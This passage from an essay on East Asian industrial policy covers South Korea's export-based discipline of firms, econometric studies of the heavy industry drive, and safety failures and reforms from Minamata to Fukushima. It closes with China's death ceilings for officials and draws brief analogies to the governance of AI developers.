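That impatience was costly because credit and capacity had already gone into the failures. Foreign debt rose from $4 billion in 1973 to $15 billion in 1978, and many of the new machinery plants stood partly idle. Park was assassinated in 1979, and in 1980 the economy shrank and inflation was 30%. His successors abandoned most of the drive.

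### Two neighbors with different arrangements

South Korea borrowed much of the plan from Japan, including parts of a Japanese program for 1958–68. But Japan's big commercial banks were private, and MITI relied more on licenses, guidance and its influence with lenders than on direct ownership. Taiwan's government owned the main banks, but it put much of its heavy industry in state enterprises and left most exporting to small and medium-sized private firms. As a result, no private group became as important to the economy as the largest chaebol.

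Taiwan grew about as fast as South Korea without such an abrupt shift into heavy industry. Its record is a good reason to doubt that a government must concentrate cheap credit on a few very large firms for a country to catch up quickly.

### Why firms had to keep their side of the bargain

The best-known account of the system is the economist Alice Amsden's *Asia's Next Giant* (1989). Governments throughout the developing world gave firms cheap loans and protection, but Amsden argued that South Korea differed because it demanded performance in exchange. It deliberately got prices "wrong" to make new industries worth entering, then disciplined the firms that took the money.

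The poor record of directed credit in most countries supports her emphasis on discipline. Vittas and Cho find in *Credit policies* that borrowers often diverted the money to other purposes and failed to repay it, and that governments struggled to end the programs. They conclude that programs work better when, among other conditions, their criteria are clear, objective and easy to monitor.

Amsden's account raises the question of why the firms didn't capture the officials. In *Governing the Market* (1990), a study mainly of Taiwan, the political economist Robert Wade pointed to the concentration of power. An authoritarian state that controlled credit and trade could steer investment, and few organized groups could block it. In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans stressed the quality of the bureaucracy. Officials recruited on merit, with long careers ahead of them, had reasons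 to resist favors, but they also needed close ties with industry to set informed targets.

South Korea fits both accounts fairly well. After reforms in 1963, it chose civil servants by open examination and promoted them on performance. Lee notes that Evans, Wade and others trace the state's autonomy to the weakness of landowners, capitalists and workers. Disbanding the unions made it easier for the government to impose targets, but it also silenced the people most likely to report dangerous conditions.

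Kim and Leipziger cite an evaluation by Stern and colleagues, which found no evidence that South Korean planners picked winning industries better than planners elsewhere. If that is right, the country's advantage came more from how it responded to results than from its first choices, so the way it measured results was especially important.

### What an export sale proved

Foreign buyers spent their own money and had no obligation to Park's ministers, so a firm had to match the price and quality of rivals in other countries to win an order. Export sales also left customs and bank records that an official could check without understanding the product. Domestic sales were much weaker evidence of a firm's competitiveness, because import controls often left customers with little choice. According to Kim and Cho, exports gave the government an objective and observable criterion of success.

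Buyers also taught firms how to meet the standard. In a 1970s survey of 112 exporters, 68% of answers about where product improvements came from named foreign sources, most often buyers. These buyers visited factories and set designs and technical specifications. The export test therefore gave firms useful information as well as a reward.

Firms could still game the export test. An exporter could sell abroad at a loss and recover the money through sales in the protected home market or through cheap credit. "Wastage allowances" gave exporters another subsidy by letting them import more materials on favorable terms than their exports required. Because the test measured exports, not profit, a firm could pass every year while its debts grew. Kim and Leipziger link this choice of measure to the firms' heavy borrowing and pursuit of growth at all costs.

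Export sales hardly reflected harm to people outside the sale. A buyer in New York would notice a shirt that fell apart, but not a worker's injured hand or a polluted river. Workers' hours were also long, averaging 54.7 a week in manufacturing in 1984, 31% more than in Japan. The car sales in Askell and colleagues' brake example leave out such harm too, as does a benchmark score for an AI model. A benchmark score is also easier to inflate than export sales, because a developer can train for the test.

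### Compulsory inspection and quality marks

One part of the export system did set a minimum standard. Japan had created a national quality mark, the JIS mark, in 1949, and a 1957 law barred designated goods from export until they passed inspection. South Korean officials wanted to avoid the reputation for shoddy exports that Japan had once had. A 1961 law created the Korean Standards (KS) mark and an agency to set standards, promote quality control and oversee export testing.

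According to Rock, a state research institute equipped and trained six nongovernmental testing institutes to inspect exports. They charged exporters fees and apparently covered their own costs. At first every exporter needed a certificate from one of them, and a product that failed could not legally be shipped. Since next year's credit depended on this year's exports, a firm whose product failed could presumably lose its cheap loans too. Inspection resembled a safety floor, a minimum result that a developer must reach to keep its support whatever its other scores, because no volume of sales could make up for a missing certificate.

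Later amendments exempted goods with the KS mark or a recognized foreign mark, as well as shipments that the buyer had agreed to inspect. The agency could also grant exemptions itself. Fee income fell, and the institutes had to look for other work.

Nobody has measured the effect of inspection on quality. Several former officials told Rock that inspection had been essential to the country's export success, and some businessmen partly agreed. But the officials were judging their own work, and many buyers inspected the goods before shipment anyway. At least one large buyer duplicated the whole inspection and testing system for a leading chaebol. Some inspectors also extorted money from firms. Rock concludes that the government's export services as a whole, including marketing and technical help, had little effect on export growth.

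Compulsory inspection may not have added much, mainly because buyers had a direct interest in catching bad goods and made their own checks. The state was often repeating work that buyers would have paid for. That reasoning doesn't extend to hazards that fall on third parties, because buyers don't inspect for those. The extortion is a warning for either kind of inspection, since an inspector can demand money for a certificate that a firm can't do without.

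### What the statistical studies found

Economists have argued for decades about whether the heavy industry drive worked. Lane's difference-in-differences study, the most detailed modern test, compares how targeted industries and other manufacturing industries changed after 1972. The comparison is credible only if the two groups would otherwise have grown in parallel. Their output did move together from 1967 to 1972, and Nixon's announcement and Park's death, both political events outside industry, started and ended the policy.

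Lane uses two sets of data, one with narrow industry categories from 1970 and one with broader categories from 1967. These are the average differences between targeted and other industries after the drive began:

| Outcome | Narrow categories | Broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +128% | +77% |
| Employment | +64% | +31%, not statistically significant |
| Investment | +81% | +25%, not statistically significant |
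| Output per worker | +17% | +17% |
| Prices | −10% | −11% |

The targeted products also became about 11 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage in world markets. The export gains grew after the subsidies ended, so an evaluation in 1980 would have missed much of the benefit. When Lane compared the same industries across countries, South Korea's still outperformed the others.

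These effects are large, but the method measures differences between industries, so it cannot detect harm that affected all of them equally, such as inflation or a weaker banking system. Lane's data also stop in 1986, eleven years before the crisis. Lane finds that investment in the other industries kept growing, which counts against the claim that the drive deprived them of investment. Kim and Leipziger had concluded that light industry suffered greatly from the loss of credit. Both findings could be true if light industry grew, but less than it would have with equal access to loans.

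*The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Choi and Levchenko, 2021) uses subsidy records to follow individual South Korean firms. The government backed foreign loans to targeted firms at interest rates far below domestic ones. A firm with the average credit subsidy had 8.6% higher annual sales growth between 1982 and 2009 than a comparable firm without one, according to *South Korea's Industrial Policy*, a National Bureau of Economic Research digest. Choi and Levchenko also built a model in which firms learn by producing but can't borrow enough to do so. In the model, South Korea's welfare would have been 3–4% lower without the industrial policy. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, while the sales difference comes more directly from the data.

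Plant-level evidence is less favorable. Kim, Lee and Shin, in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, find that output and labor productivity grew faster in targeted industries and regions. Total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given amount of labor, capital and materials, also grew faster in individual plants, but not in the targeted industries and regions as a whole. This was because misallocation worsened, especially among new plants, with too many resources going to the less productive ones.

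For example, suppose two plants have equal amounts of capital and productivity levels of 1 and 2, so the industry average is 1.5. Both then improve by 10%, to 1.1 and 2.2. If cheap loans raise the weaker plant's share of the capital from 50% to 64%, the industry average is still about 1.5, even though both plants have improved.

Subsidized entry was also a problem in Chinese shipbuilding. The economists Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur estimated a model of the industry's subsidies in the 2000s and early 2010s. They found that support greatly increased investment, the number of shipyards and China's share of the world market, but left the industry fragmented, with much idle capacity. They judged subsidies for new entrants wasteful and found that subsidies for production and investment did better. Subsidies targeted at the more productive yards would have done less damage. A government that ranks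 firms on results and drops the worst is trying to solve this problem, but it still has to fund the weak firms before it can identify them.

Older studies found less evidence that industrial policy worked. Jong-Wha Lee (1996) found that South Korean industries with more protection had lower productivity growth, and Beason and Weinstein (1996) found no positive link between Japanese industrial policy and the development of the industries it supported. Lane classes both as correlational. If governments tend to protect struggling industries, support will be correlated with poor results even if it helps. The newer studies reduce this problem by using a sudden change in policy, but they cover only one country's drive under unusual military pressure. They don't refute the finding about Japan, where the policies were different.

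The headline results in these studies cover output, jobs, prices, productivity, exports and economic welfare, but not safety outcomes such as injuries, dangerous products or pollution. The studies therefore provide good evidence that conditional support can change what firms do on a large scale, but no evidence either way on whether the firms became more careless in the process.

### How the threat lost its force

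A threat to withdraw support works only if the government can tolerate the consequences of carrying it out. Even under Park, the state was stricter with individual firms than with big business as a whole. In August 1972 it froze the debts that heavily indebted companies owed to informal "curb-market" lenders, to prevent a wave of bankruptcies. The lenders bore the loss, and the companies that had borrowed too much survived. Firms could reasonably conclude that the state would rescue them if enough of them were heavily in debt.

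The drive made the largest firms harder to punish. When overcapacity appeared in 1979, the government pushed companies to merge or leave industries such as power equipment and cars. To support the mergers, it offered special loans, swapped debt for shares and suspended loan repayments. Lee reports that the 30 largest chaebol took over 56 of the 78 firms involved in these state-led reorganizations. The state penalized weak firms as it had promised, but it also subsidized the groups that took them over, which left it with fewer and larger firms to discipline.

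During the 1980s the government sold its commercial banks to private shareholders and cut most of the special rates. But it kept much of its influence over lending, and the banks still held the bad loans from the 1970s. Four years before the crisis, Kim and Leipziger warned that government and business implicitly shared the risk on borrowed money and that the financial sector remained severely weakened. Kim and Cho also list overborrowing by large firms, concentrated economic power and bad loans among the main costs of directed credit.

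In the 1990s the state loosened its control further. It stopped coordinating investment and quickly opened the financial system without putting adequate safeguards in place, while the chaebol kept expanding on borrowed money. Banks had spent decades following instructions and were poor at judging risk. They also had reason to keep lending to a troubled chaebol, because cutting it off would expose their own losses. Late in 1997 the currency lost half its value, and the government agreed to a $56 billion rescue led by the International Monetary Fund.

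Economists disagree about the cause. Some blame the cozy relations among ministries, banks and chaebol, while others blame hasty liberalization and too little regulation. Lee combines the two, arguing that the old institutions had stopped working as the chaebol gained power, and that the government dismantled them without building new ones. Lee's account fits the record better than either explanation alone. The bad debts and implicit guarantees were visible by the early 1990s, so liberalization did not create them. But the older system had survived the recession of 1980, when the state still had enough control over finance to force a restructuring.

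## Accidents and safety reforms in catch-up industries

The statistical studies of South Korean industrial policy measured output and exports, so most evidence on safety in catch-up industries comes from accidents and the inquiries that followed. These inquiries are good at establishing who knew what, but they are a poor guide to how common a failure was because they leave out factories where no one was harmed.

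### Mercury poisoning at Minamata

In the 1950s Japan had a trade deficit, and plastics were among the exports that helped reduce it. The chemical company Chisso made acetaldehyde at its factory in the southern city of Minamata, and in 1952 it began turning this into octanol, a plastics ingredient that Japan had previously imported. By 1959 the factory produced 85% of the country's octanol. The factory used mercury in its process, and its waste water carried methylmercury, a nerve poison, into the sea.

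Kumamoto Prefecture had the power to ban the sale of contaminated fish, and it sought advice from the national health ministry. MITI had no duty to protect the fishermen, but it had more influence than the officials who did. According to the European Environment Agency's *Minamata disease*, MITI officers wrote every week to the government's water quality section, insisting that it never ban the waste water. They argued that Japan could not grow if the government stopped a company as big as Chisso. One of the paper's three authors had studied the disease since 1961. The paper takes the patients' side, but it draws on court testimony and official letters.

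A doctor at the factory's own hospital reported the disease on 1 May 1956. By November, researchers at Kumamoto University had traced it to fish from the bay and suspected the factory's effluent. But in 1957 the health ministry declined to apply the food safety law because it had no clear evidence that *all* the fish in the area were poisonous. Shizuoka Prefecture had used the same law against shellfish in 1950 with no stronger evidence. When a lawyer later asked the official responsible why he had gone beyond the law to fight polio but had not applied the food safety law at Minamata, he replied that there had been no Chisso behind the polio outbreak.

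In October 1959 the hospital's director induced the disease in a cat by feeding it the factory's waste water. Chisso kept the result secret and stopped his experiments. MITI ordered the company to install treatment equipment that year, but the equipment did not remove methylmercury, and Chisso gave the university researchers a fake sample. MITI also argued that Chisso could not be the cause because no patients had appeared near similar factories, but in 1965 patients appeared in Niigata, near the second-largest producer.

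The government accepted the cause of the disease in September 1968, four months after acetaldehyde production had ended for commercial reasons. By 2011 it had recognized 2,273 patients, but not several tens of thousands of others who had symptoms. The Niigata outbreak, which came nine years after researchers had identified the danger at Minamata, affected more than 1,500 people.

Once reform began, it moved quickly. In late 1970 Japan's parliament passed or amended fourteen laws in a session that became known as the Pollution Diet. It deleted a clause that had required environmental protection to be in harmony with economic development. The new laws let prefectures set stricter limits on waste water than the national ones and made exceeding a limit a crime in itself. An Environment Agency opened in July 1971. Victims won four major pollution lawsuits between 1971 and 1973, and the Minamata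 court voided contracts in which patients had given up future claims in return for small payments of "sympathy money".

The state also provided credit for pollution control. The Japan Development Bank and a public pollution-control corporation gave companies low-interest loans for treatment equipment, and a 1971 law required many factories to appoint qualified pollution managers. Japan's sulfur dioxide emissions fell by roughly three-quarters during the 1970s. Expensive oil and slower growth account for some of the decline, but the episode shows that a developmental state can direct credit toward safety when the law gives firms a reason to borrow for it.

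### The Seongsu Bridge and the Sampoong store

South Korea's governments wanted roads, bridges and buildings quickly as Seoul spread south across the Han River. Dong Ah, a construction chaebol, finished the Seongsu Bridge in 1979, and the city government was responsible for inspecting and maintaining it. The Sampoong department store, which opened in 1990, was a private project, and a district office approved its plans.

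On the morning of 21 October 1994, a 48-meter section of the bridge fell into the river and 32 people died. Investigators blamed defective welds in the steel that held up the section, along with heavy traffic and the city's poor maintenance. At Sampoong, the owners had changed the design during construction, making the columns thinner and adding a fifth floor. District officials took bribes to approve the changes. Cracks spread through the top floor in 1995, and on 29 June managers discussed the danger with engineers but kept the store open. It collapsed that evening, killing 502 people and injuring 937.

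A January 1995 law required regular safety inspections of major structures, and a new public corporation began carrying them out. The courts convicted Dong Ah employees and city officials over the bridge, and sent Sampoong's chairman to prison. These reforms did not reach every industry. The ferry Sewol capsized in 2014, killing 304 people, after its owner had added cabins and overloaded it with cargo.

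The Seongsu Bridge collapse fits the catch-up account better than the Sampoong department store collapse does. South Korea judged its builders partly by the contracts they won abroad, which were poor evidence of the quality of their welds in Seoul. Sampoong's owners wanted rent from shops, and bribery of building inspectors also occurs in countries with little or no industrial policy.

### South Korean aviation before and after Guam

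Park's government persuaded the Hanjin group to take over the state airline in 1969. By 2001 Korean Air was the second-largest cargo airline in the world. The Korean Civil Aviation Bureau, which oversaw its safety, was a division of the construction and transport ministry.

On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill three miles short of the runway at Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the captain's handling of the approach and his colleagues' failure to check it, with fatigue and poor training as contributing causes. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000), the airline trained its crews on only one type of approach without full vertical guidance, at one airport in Seoul, and tested them on the same approach. The Korean Civil Aviation Bureau had assigned two operations inspectors to the airline, neither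 of them qualified on the 747. Neither the airline nor the bureau had looked into signs of wider problems in the airline's training.

American regulators were also at fault. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had deliberately restricted the system at Guam that warned controllers of low-flying aircraft. In 1996, it had also given South Korea its top rating for safety oversight.

The South Korean government punished the airline by restricting its routes, which the state controlled. Flight International reported that cuts in October 1998 cost Korean Air about $30 million. After another jet overran a runway at Pohang in March 1999, the government reduced the airline's flights on that route from 35 a week to 18 for six months and barred it from adding domestic routes for a year. It then froze new international routes, for a year according to FreightWaves' *Korean Air Banned from Adding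 International Flights* and for 18 months according to Park's *Korea Says FAA to Downgrade Safety Rating* (2001). A ministry that promoted the industry had made part of its support depend on the airline's accident record, and a safety condition on an AI subsidy would work in a similar way.

Delta, Air Canada and Air France also penalized Korean Air by suspending their codeshares, which are agreements to sell seats on each other's flights. These partners had a direct interest in Korean Air's safety because their own customers flew on its planes.

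Earlier penalties had fallen on the airline, but in August 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acted against the ministry. It downgraded South Korea to Category 2, meaning that the government did not oversee its airlines to international standards. Under the FAA's rules (2001), South Korean carriers could keep their existing US flights but could not add any. Park reports an estimated cost of $180.5 million a year to the two main airlines. Asiana, the smaller of the two, also lost its codeshare with American Airlines. The transport minister lost his job. UPI (2001) reported that South Korea regained the top rating in December and that Delta, after its own review of Korean Air, was preparing to resume codesharing.

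The reorganization included a new safety authority, a separate accident investigation board, many more inspectors and recertification of 18 operators, according to the South Korean government's *Experience with ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* (2004). In 2000, ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, had found that South Korea was not effectively implementing 22% of the standards it checked. By 2002 the figure was 2.5%. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2015), in *Korea's Aviation Policies*, report that the country met 98.8% of ICAO's standards in 2008 and had gone ten years without an aviation death. They contrast this with the short-term measures that earlier governments had announced after each crash.

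The FAA's downgrade came too late to explain much of the improvement in the accident record. Korean Air's run of fatal crashes ended near London in December 1999, twenty months before the FAA acted. By the time of the downgrade, the South Korean government had cut the airline's routes, its partners had left, and it had hired an outside company to oversee pilot training. Five major losses in three years was also exceptionally bad, so the record would probably have improved somewhat anyway. The downgrade probably did more to reform the ministry, which rewrote laws and recruited inspectors under a deadline.

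Even that reform was incomplete. In December 2024 a Jeju Air jet landed at Muan with its wheels up and hit a concrete structure beyond the runway, killing 179 of the 181 people aboard. Police have sought the indictment of seven transport ministry officials, according to 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026). The reporter Kim Ye-ji (2026) writes that police accuse them of issuing false papers after the crash to show that the structure met the rules. The accident investigation board remained under the ministry until after the crash, when the government moved it to the prime minister's office. Jeong Jong-o (2026) reports that the board's new chair has promised to strengthen its independence. The business newspaper Edaily (2026) found that the ministry had added no aviation safety inspectors in the year after the crash, and that outsiders could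 hardly tell whether airlines had acted in time on more than 2,200 corrective orders and recommendations since 2022.

### The Wenzhou rail collision

China wanted the world's largest high-speed rail network and its own technology to run it. The Ministry of Railways planned and owned the lines, operated the trains and regulated their safety. It opened the Beijing–Shanghai line in June 2011, ahead of the original schedule and on the eve of the Communist Party's ninetieth anniversary.

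Three weeks later, on 23 July, lightning damaged signaling equipment near Wenzhou, which kept showing a stretch of track as empty after a train had stopped on it. A second train ran into the first, and 40 people died and 172 were injured. The State Council's investigators found that a state-owned company had designed the equipment badly and that the ministry had approved it without adequate review or testing. They also blamed staff for mishandling the emergency. The inquiry did not find that anyone had foreseen the collision, but the ministry already knew it had skipped checks that might have revealed the fault.

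Officials first tried to control the story, and workers buried part of the wreckage. Passengers and journalists spread pictures online, and public anger forced a fuller inquiry. The government then cut train speeds, paused approvals of new lines and ordered safety checks. In 2013 it abolished the railway ministry and divided its work between a railway company and a separate regulator under the transport ministry. The network is now several times as long and has had no comparable collision. China was able to make its trains safer while still expanding the network rapidly, although the regulator and the company both still answer to the same government.

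### The Fukushima nuclear accident

Japan's governments promoted nuclear power to reduce dependence on imported fuel. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), MITI's successor, was in charge of that policy, and the nuclear safety agency, NISA, was part of METI.

The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi could withstand a tsunami of about 5.7 meters. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that one might reach 15.7 meters, but it asked an engineering society to study the question instead of building defenses. TEPCO gave that figure to the nuclear regulator, NISA, on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), set up by Japan's parliament, concluded that both the company and the regulators had known for years that a tsunami could cut off the plant's power. Nuclear Engineering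 International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission also found "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to oversee.

About 160,000 people left their homes. The government attributes one worker's death to radiation, but officials have linked more than 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to the hardship that followed, much of it caused by evacuation.

In 2012 Japan abolished NISA and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside METI. Existing reactors had to meet new standards before restarting, and the law restricted senior staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. The refusal is some evidence that the authority regulates differently from NISA.

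Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2026) describes a weakness it calls "homework style" regulation, which creating a new agency does not fix by itself. The authority sets tasks, the operator completes them, and everyone treats a pass as proof of safety. Alternatively, the authority can set an objective, such as protecting residents if an accident occurs, and leave the operator to show how it will achieve that.

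Fukushima is an imperfect example of an accident in a catch-up industry, because Japan had already been rich for decades. It is better evidence that arrangements made to promote an industry can outlast the reason for them.

### What brought the reforms

Elections alone did not bring about safety reforms. Japan was a democracy throughout the twelve years its government protected Chisso. The fishermen were poor and few, and many of their neighbors depended on the factory. Pollution became a national issue when it reached the cities, where it helped opposition candidates such as Ryokichi Minobe, elected governor of Tokyo in 1967, win office. In South Korea, the people of Seoul chose a mayor for the first time since 1960 two days before Sampoong collapsed. China reformed its railways without competitive elections. In all three countries, however, officials acted after they lost control of the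 information through the press, a lawsuit or phone photographs.

Courts mattered most in Japan's pollution cases, where they made polluters pay for past harm. The judgments came after the 1970 laws and so cannot have directly caused them, though the Niigata case had been in court since 1967. Courts did much less after Fukushima. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable, and by then parliament had replaced the nuclear regulator.

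Higher income probably made safety affordable and led people to expect more of it, but it doesn't explain the timing of reform well. South Korea lost its aviation safety rating in August 2001 and regained it that December, when the country was not noticeably richer.

Foreign buyers had almost no power over safety at Minamata, where the harm fell on people who were neither buyers nor sellers, but they had a lot of power in aviation. Delta's customers could die in a Korean Air crash, and the US government could restrict Korean Air's growth in a valuable market.

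The industrial ministries rarely initiated reforms, but they were useful once others pushed them to act. Japan's MITI fought wastewater controls and later helped firms pay for them. South Korea's transport ministry penalized Korean Air by cutting its routes while running an oversight system that the FAA found inadequate.

### Boeing, the bullet train and the problem of chosen cases

National prestige and a deadline can coexist with excellent engineering, as Japan's bullet train shows. The state railway opened it in 1964, in the middle of the growth drive and in time for the Tokyo Olympics, and no passenger has died in a collision or derailment on it in more than sixty years. Anyone who looks only at accidents in catch-up industries will find conflicts of interest but miss cases like this one.

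The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of haste without a catch-up program. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011 because Airbus was taking orders with a more efficient rival. It wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Two crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people.

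A US House committee found that commercial pressure, concealment by Boeing and weak oversight all contributed to the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The FAA grounded the fleet for twenty months after the second crash, and Congress tightened the certification rules in 2020.

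Boeing has close ties to the state as a leading exporter and military supplier, but no ministry was ranking it against a catch-up target. Market competition produced the same deadline pressure and the same compromised regulator, so neither proves that a national program made an industry more dangerous.

### Workplace deaths at similar incomes

Workplace death rates include ordinary accidents from every year, so using them avoids the problem of choosing famous disasters. The table compares four countries when each had an average income of roughly $17,000–19,000 a person in 2011 dollars, as estimated by the Maddison Project, a database of historical incomes. The death rates come from national statistics, though Japan's was calculated from total deaths and the number of employees.

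| Country and year | Deaths per 100,000 workers | Main difference in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1974 | 2.9 | Leaves out most road accidents |
| Japan, 1974 | about 12 | Includes road accidents at work |
| Turkey, 2011 | about 15 | Covers insured workers only |
| South Korea, 1995 | about 34 | Covers insured workers only, and includes deaths from disease |

South Korea looks worst even after a generous allowance for disease. Spain and Portugal, with incomes not far from South Korea's in the mid-1990s, had rates below 10 on the European Union's measure. Work was far more dangerous in Japan than in Britain, though a larger share of Japan's people worked in factories and construction. Turkey's rate was at least as high as Japan's, yet few scholars class it as a developmental state. Unsafe work at this level of income is therefore common without the developmental-state model, and the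 comparison supports only a suspicion that South Korea's version made it worse. Weak unions and the heavy use of small subcontractors could also explain South Korea's rate, although Park was partly responsible for weakening the unions.

Japan's record over time counts against a simple link between fast growth and danger. Work-related deaths peaked at about 6,700 in 1961. By 1970 they had fallen to about 6,000 while the number of employees had grown by a third, so the death rate fell by about a third during the fastest growth in the country's history. The rate fell faster after a new safety law in 1972 and the economic slowdown of 1973, and by 1981 annual deaths were below 3,000.

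South Korea's safety record later improved, but in 2022 its labor ministry still put the rate of fatal workplace accidents at 4.3 per 100,000 workers, 34th among the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The ministry compared this with Britain's rate in the 1970s, when Britain's average income was about half of South Korea's in 2022. Directed credit on the old scale had ended decades earlier, so either its effects on working habits lasted a very long time or something else was keeping the rate high.

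### What carries over to software

In nearly every case, people inside the organization had the important evidence before the public did. Chisso had the results of its cat experiment, TEPCO had its wave calculation, and Boeing knew about the new software. An AI developer is in the same position because it tests its models first and decides which results to publish. Korean Air's habit of training and examining pilots on one approach resembles training a model for a known safety test. A ministry that cannot hire enough inspectors qualified on the 747 will probably struggle to hire people who can evaluate a frontier model.

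Other features of these cases depended on physical location. Cats and birds died around Minamata Bay before anyone diagnosed a patient, and the patients lived near the outfall. When a fraudster or hacker uses an AI model, the victims are scattered, and little connects them to one developer. Foreign pressure would also be harder to apply to AI. The FAA could stop South Korean airlines from adding flights to the United States because the aircraft had to land there, and it could judge South Korea against standards that governments had already agreed on. A model can cross a border as a file, and no comparable international standard exists for AI oversight.

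A dangerous AI model could be easier or harder to withdraw than an aircraft, depending on how the developer releases it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user in hours, whereas Boeing needed twenty months to return its planes to service. If the company has published the model's weights, or parameters, it cannot recall the copies. Some national programs may require their champions to publish weights so that domestic firms can build on them. Those models cannot be withdrawn as the 737 MAX was after its two crashes, so safety testing has to happen before release.

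## What happened when China put safety into its officials' targets

China's government judged local officials mainly by economic growth, and in 2004 it added limits on accidental deaths to the targets that decided their careers. Provinces adopted the strictest version of the rule in different years, so economists can compare places and companies before and after the change, which isn't possible with histories of single accidents.

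### How officials earned promotion

Chinese local leaders answer to the level of government above them, not to voters. Provincial leaders evaluate their cities' mayors and party secretaries and choose which to promote. Shi and Xi, in *Race to Safety*, call this relative performance evaluation, because city leaders have to outperform others in their province. After the Mao era, economic growth became the most important criterion. City leaders must normally retire at 60, and most move to ceremonial posts a year or two earlier, so a few poor years can end an ambitious official's career.

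This arrangement was bad for coal miners. Coal provided more than 70% of China's energy and much of mining districts' revenue. Local governments owned most of the small "township and village" mines and also enforced the safety rules in them. They could improve safety by paying for inspectors and equipment or by closing mines, but either could slow growth. In 2000, the death rate in Chinese coal mines was 15 times India's and 140 times that of the United States. Coal mining employed less than 4% of industrial workers but accounted for more than 45% of industrial deaths.

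### Collusion between officials and mines

Until 1998, a coal ministry had the conflicting jobs of raising output and keeping miners safe. The central government then abolished it and handed the large state mines to the provinces. In *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, Jia and Nie (2017) argue that this made it easier for local governments to collude with mines. In their model, a colluding government lets a mine use dangerous but more profitable methods. They find that death rates were higher under decentralization. The 2011 working version uses provincial data from 1995 to 2005 to compare 1998–2000, when the provinces had control, with the more centralized years before and after.

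Nie and Jiang (2011), in a Chinese-language study of the large state mines, looked for signs of collusion. They could not observe bribes or favors, so they used as proxies whether the deputy governor in charge of safety came from the province, was in his fifth year in office, or was over 50 in his current post. These proxies predicted higher death rates in 1998–2002, when the provinces ran the mines, but not in 1995–1997, when the mines were under central control, or in 2003–2005, after the safety inspectorate became a central body separate from both local government and coal production.

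Each of these periods covers only a few years, and a deputy governor's birthplace is a crude measure of collusion, so finding no significant effect after 2003 doesn't prove that collusion stopped. But the timing supports the case for separating a safety regulator from the officials who want more output. Japan separated the two in nuclear power only after Fukushima.

### Limits on accidental deaths

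In 2004 the central government began giving each province a "death ceiling", a maximum number of accidental deaths for the year, and each province divided its quota among its cities. Many provinces then adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred officials who exceeded their limit from promotion. According to *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang 2015), Guangdong was the first to do so, in 2005, and 20 of the 31 provincial authorities had such rules by mid-2014. Under these rules, strong economic growth could not make up for too many deaths.

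In a separate study, *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Fisman and Wang examined the ceilings using deaths that provinces reported between 2005 and 2012. Reported totals often fell just below the ceiling and much less often just above it. Honest reports should fall on either side about equally often, because accidents are partly a matter of luck. Shi and Xi note that the evidence of manipulation appears only when the data include the fourth quarter, when officials know how close they are to the ceiling. It is more likely that officials left some deaths out of the count than that they prevented them. A province near its ceiling could save lives by closing its mines for December, but accidents are too random for such closures to produce so sharp a break.

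The same study also has evidence in favor of the program. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that passed the incentive down to city officials. A province's deaths in one year affected its ceiling for the next, so officials might have inflated the figure in a good year to avoid a lower ceiling. Fisman and Wang found no sign of this.

### Competition among cities

A ceiling gives officials no reason to improve once they are well below it, but competition with other cities might. Shi and Xi studied 163 coal-producing cities over the 44 quarters from 2001 to 2011. They tested whether deaths in a city rose and fell with deaths in the other coal cities of its province, whose leaders competed with its own for promotion.

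In the main estimate, when average deaths in the rival cities were 10% lower, a city's own deaths were roughly 4% lower (a coefficient of 0.376). This link was less than a tenth as strong for cities within 300 kilometers but in another province as for equally close cities in the same province, which counts against shared geology or coal prices as the explanation.

Several other results also fit competition for promotion:

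- The link was stronger between cities with similar incomes, whose leaders were more likely to compete for the same posts.
- It grew after 2005, when the government raised the inspectorate to a full ministry and made local leaders answerable for accidents.
- Cities with more deaths than the provincial average responded more to their rivals.
- Cities whose party secretary was born in the province responded less, which fits the evidence on collusion.

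Shi and Xi found no significant link for workplace deaths outside coal mining. The death ceilings covered other kinds of accident too, but coal had its own inspectorate and far more press coverage. A limit on deaths may therefore have little effect unless inspectors or the press are also watching.

The study's main weakness is that a provincial safety campaign would also make cities in that province improve together. Shi and Xi allow for provincial trends, political cycles and new safety decrees. When they remove everything that affects a whole province in a given quarter, the estimate is still 0.334. The same adjustment makes the estimate from a second method, which uses rivals' deaths in the previous quarter, too imprecise to be evidence for or against competition. Competition is a plausible explanation, but Shi and Xi accept that they cannot rule out every common cause.

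Cities could also have been competing to underreport deaths. *Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation* finds that political rivals in Chinese cities spurred each other to exaggerate economic results, and that exaggerating improved an official's chance of promotion. Shi and Xi tested for underreporting by dropping the fourth quarter, when manipulation seems to be concentrated, and the link remained. They also checked whether the link was stronger in cities far from the provincial capital, where supervision is harder, and it was not. Neither test would detect officials who hid deaths year-round and at any distance from the capital.

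### Companies run by former officials

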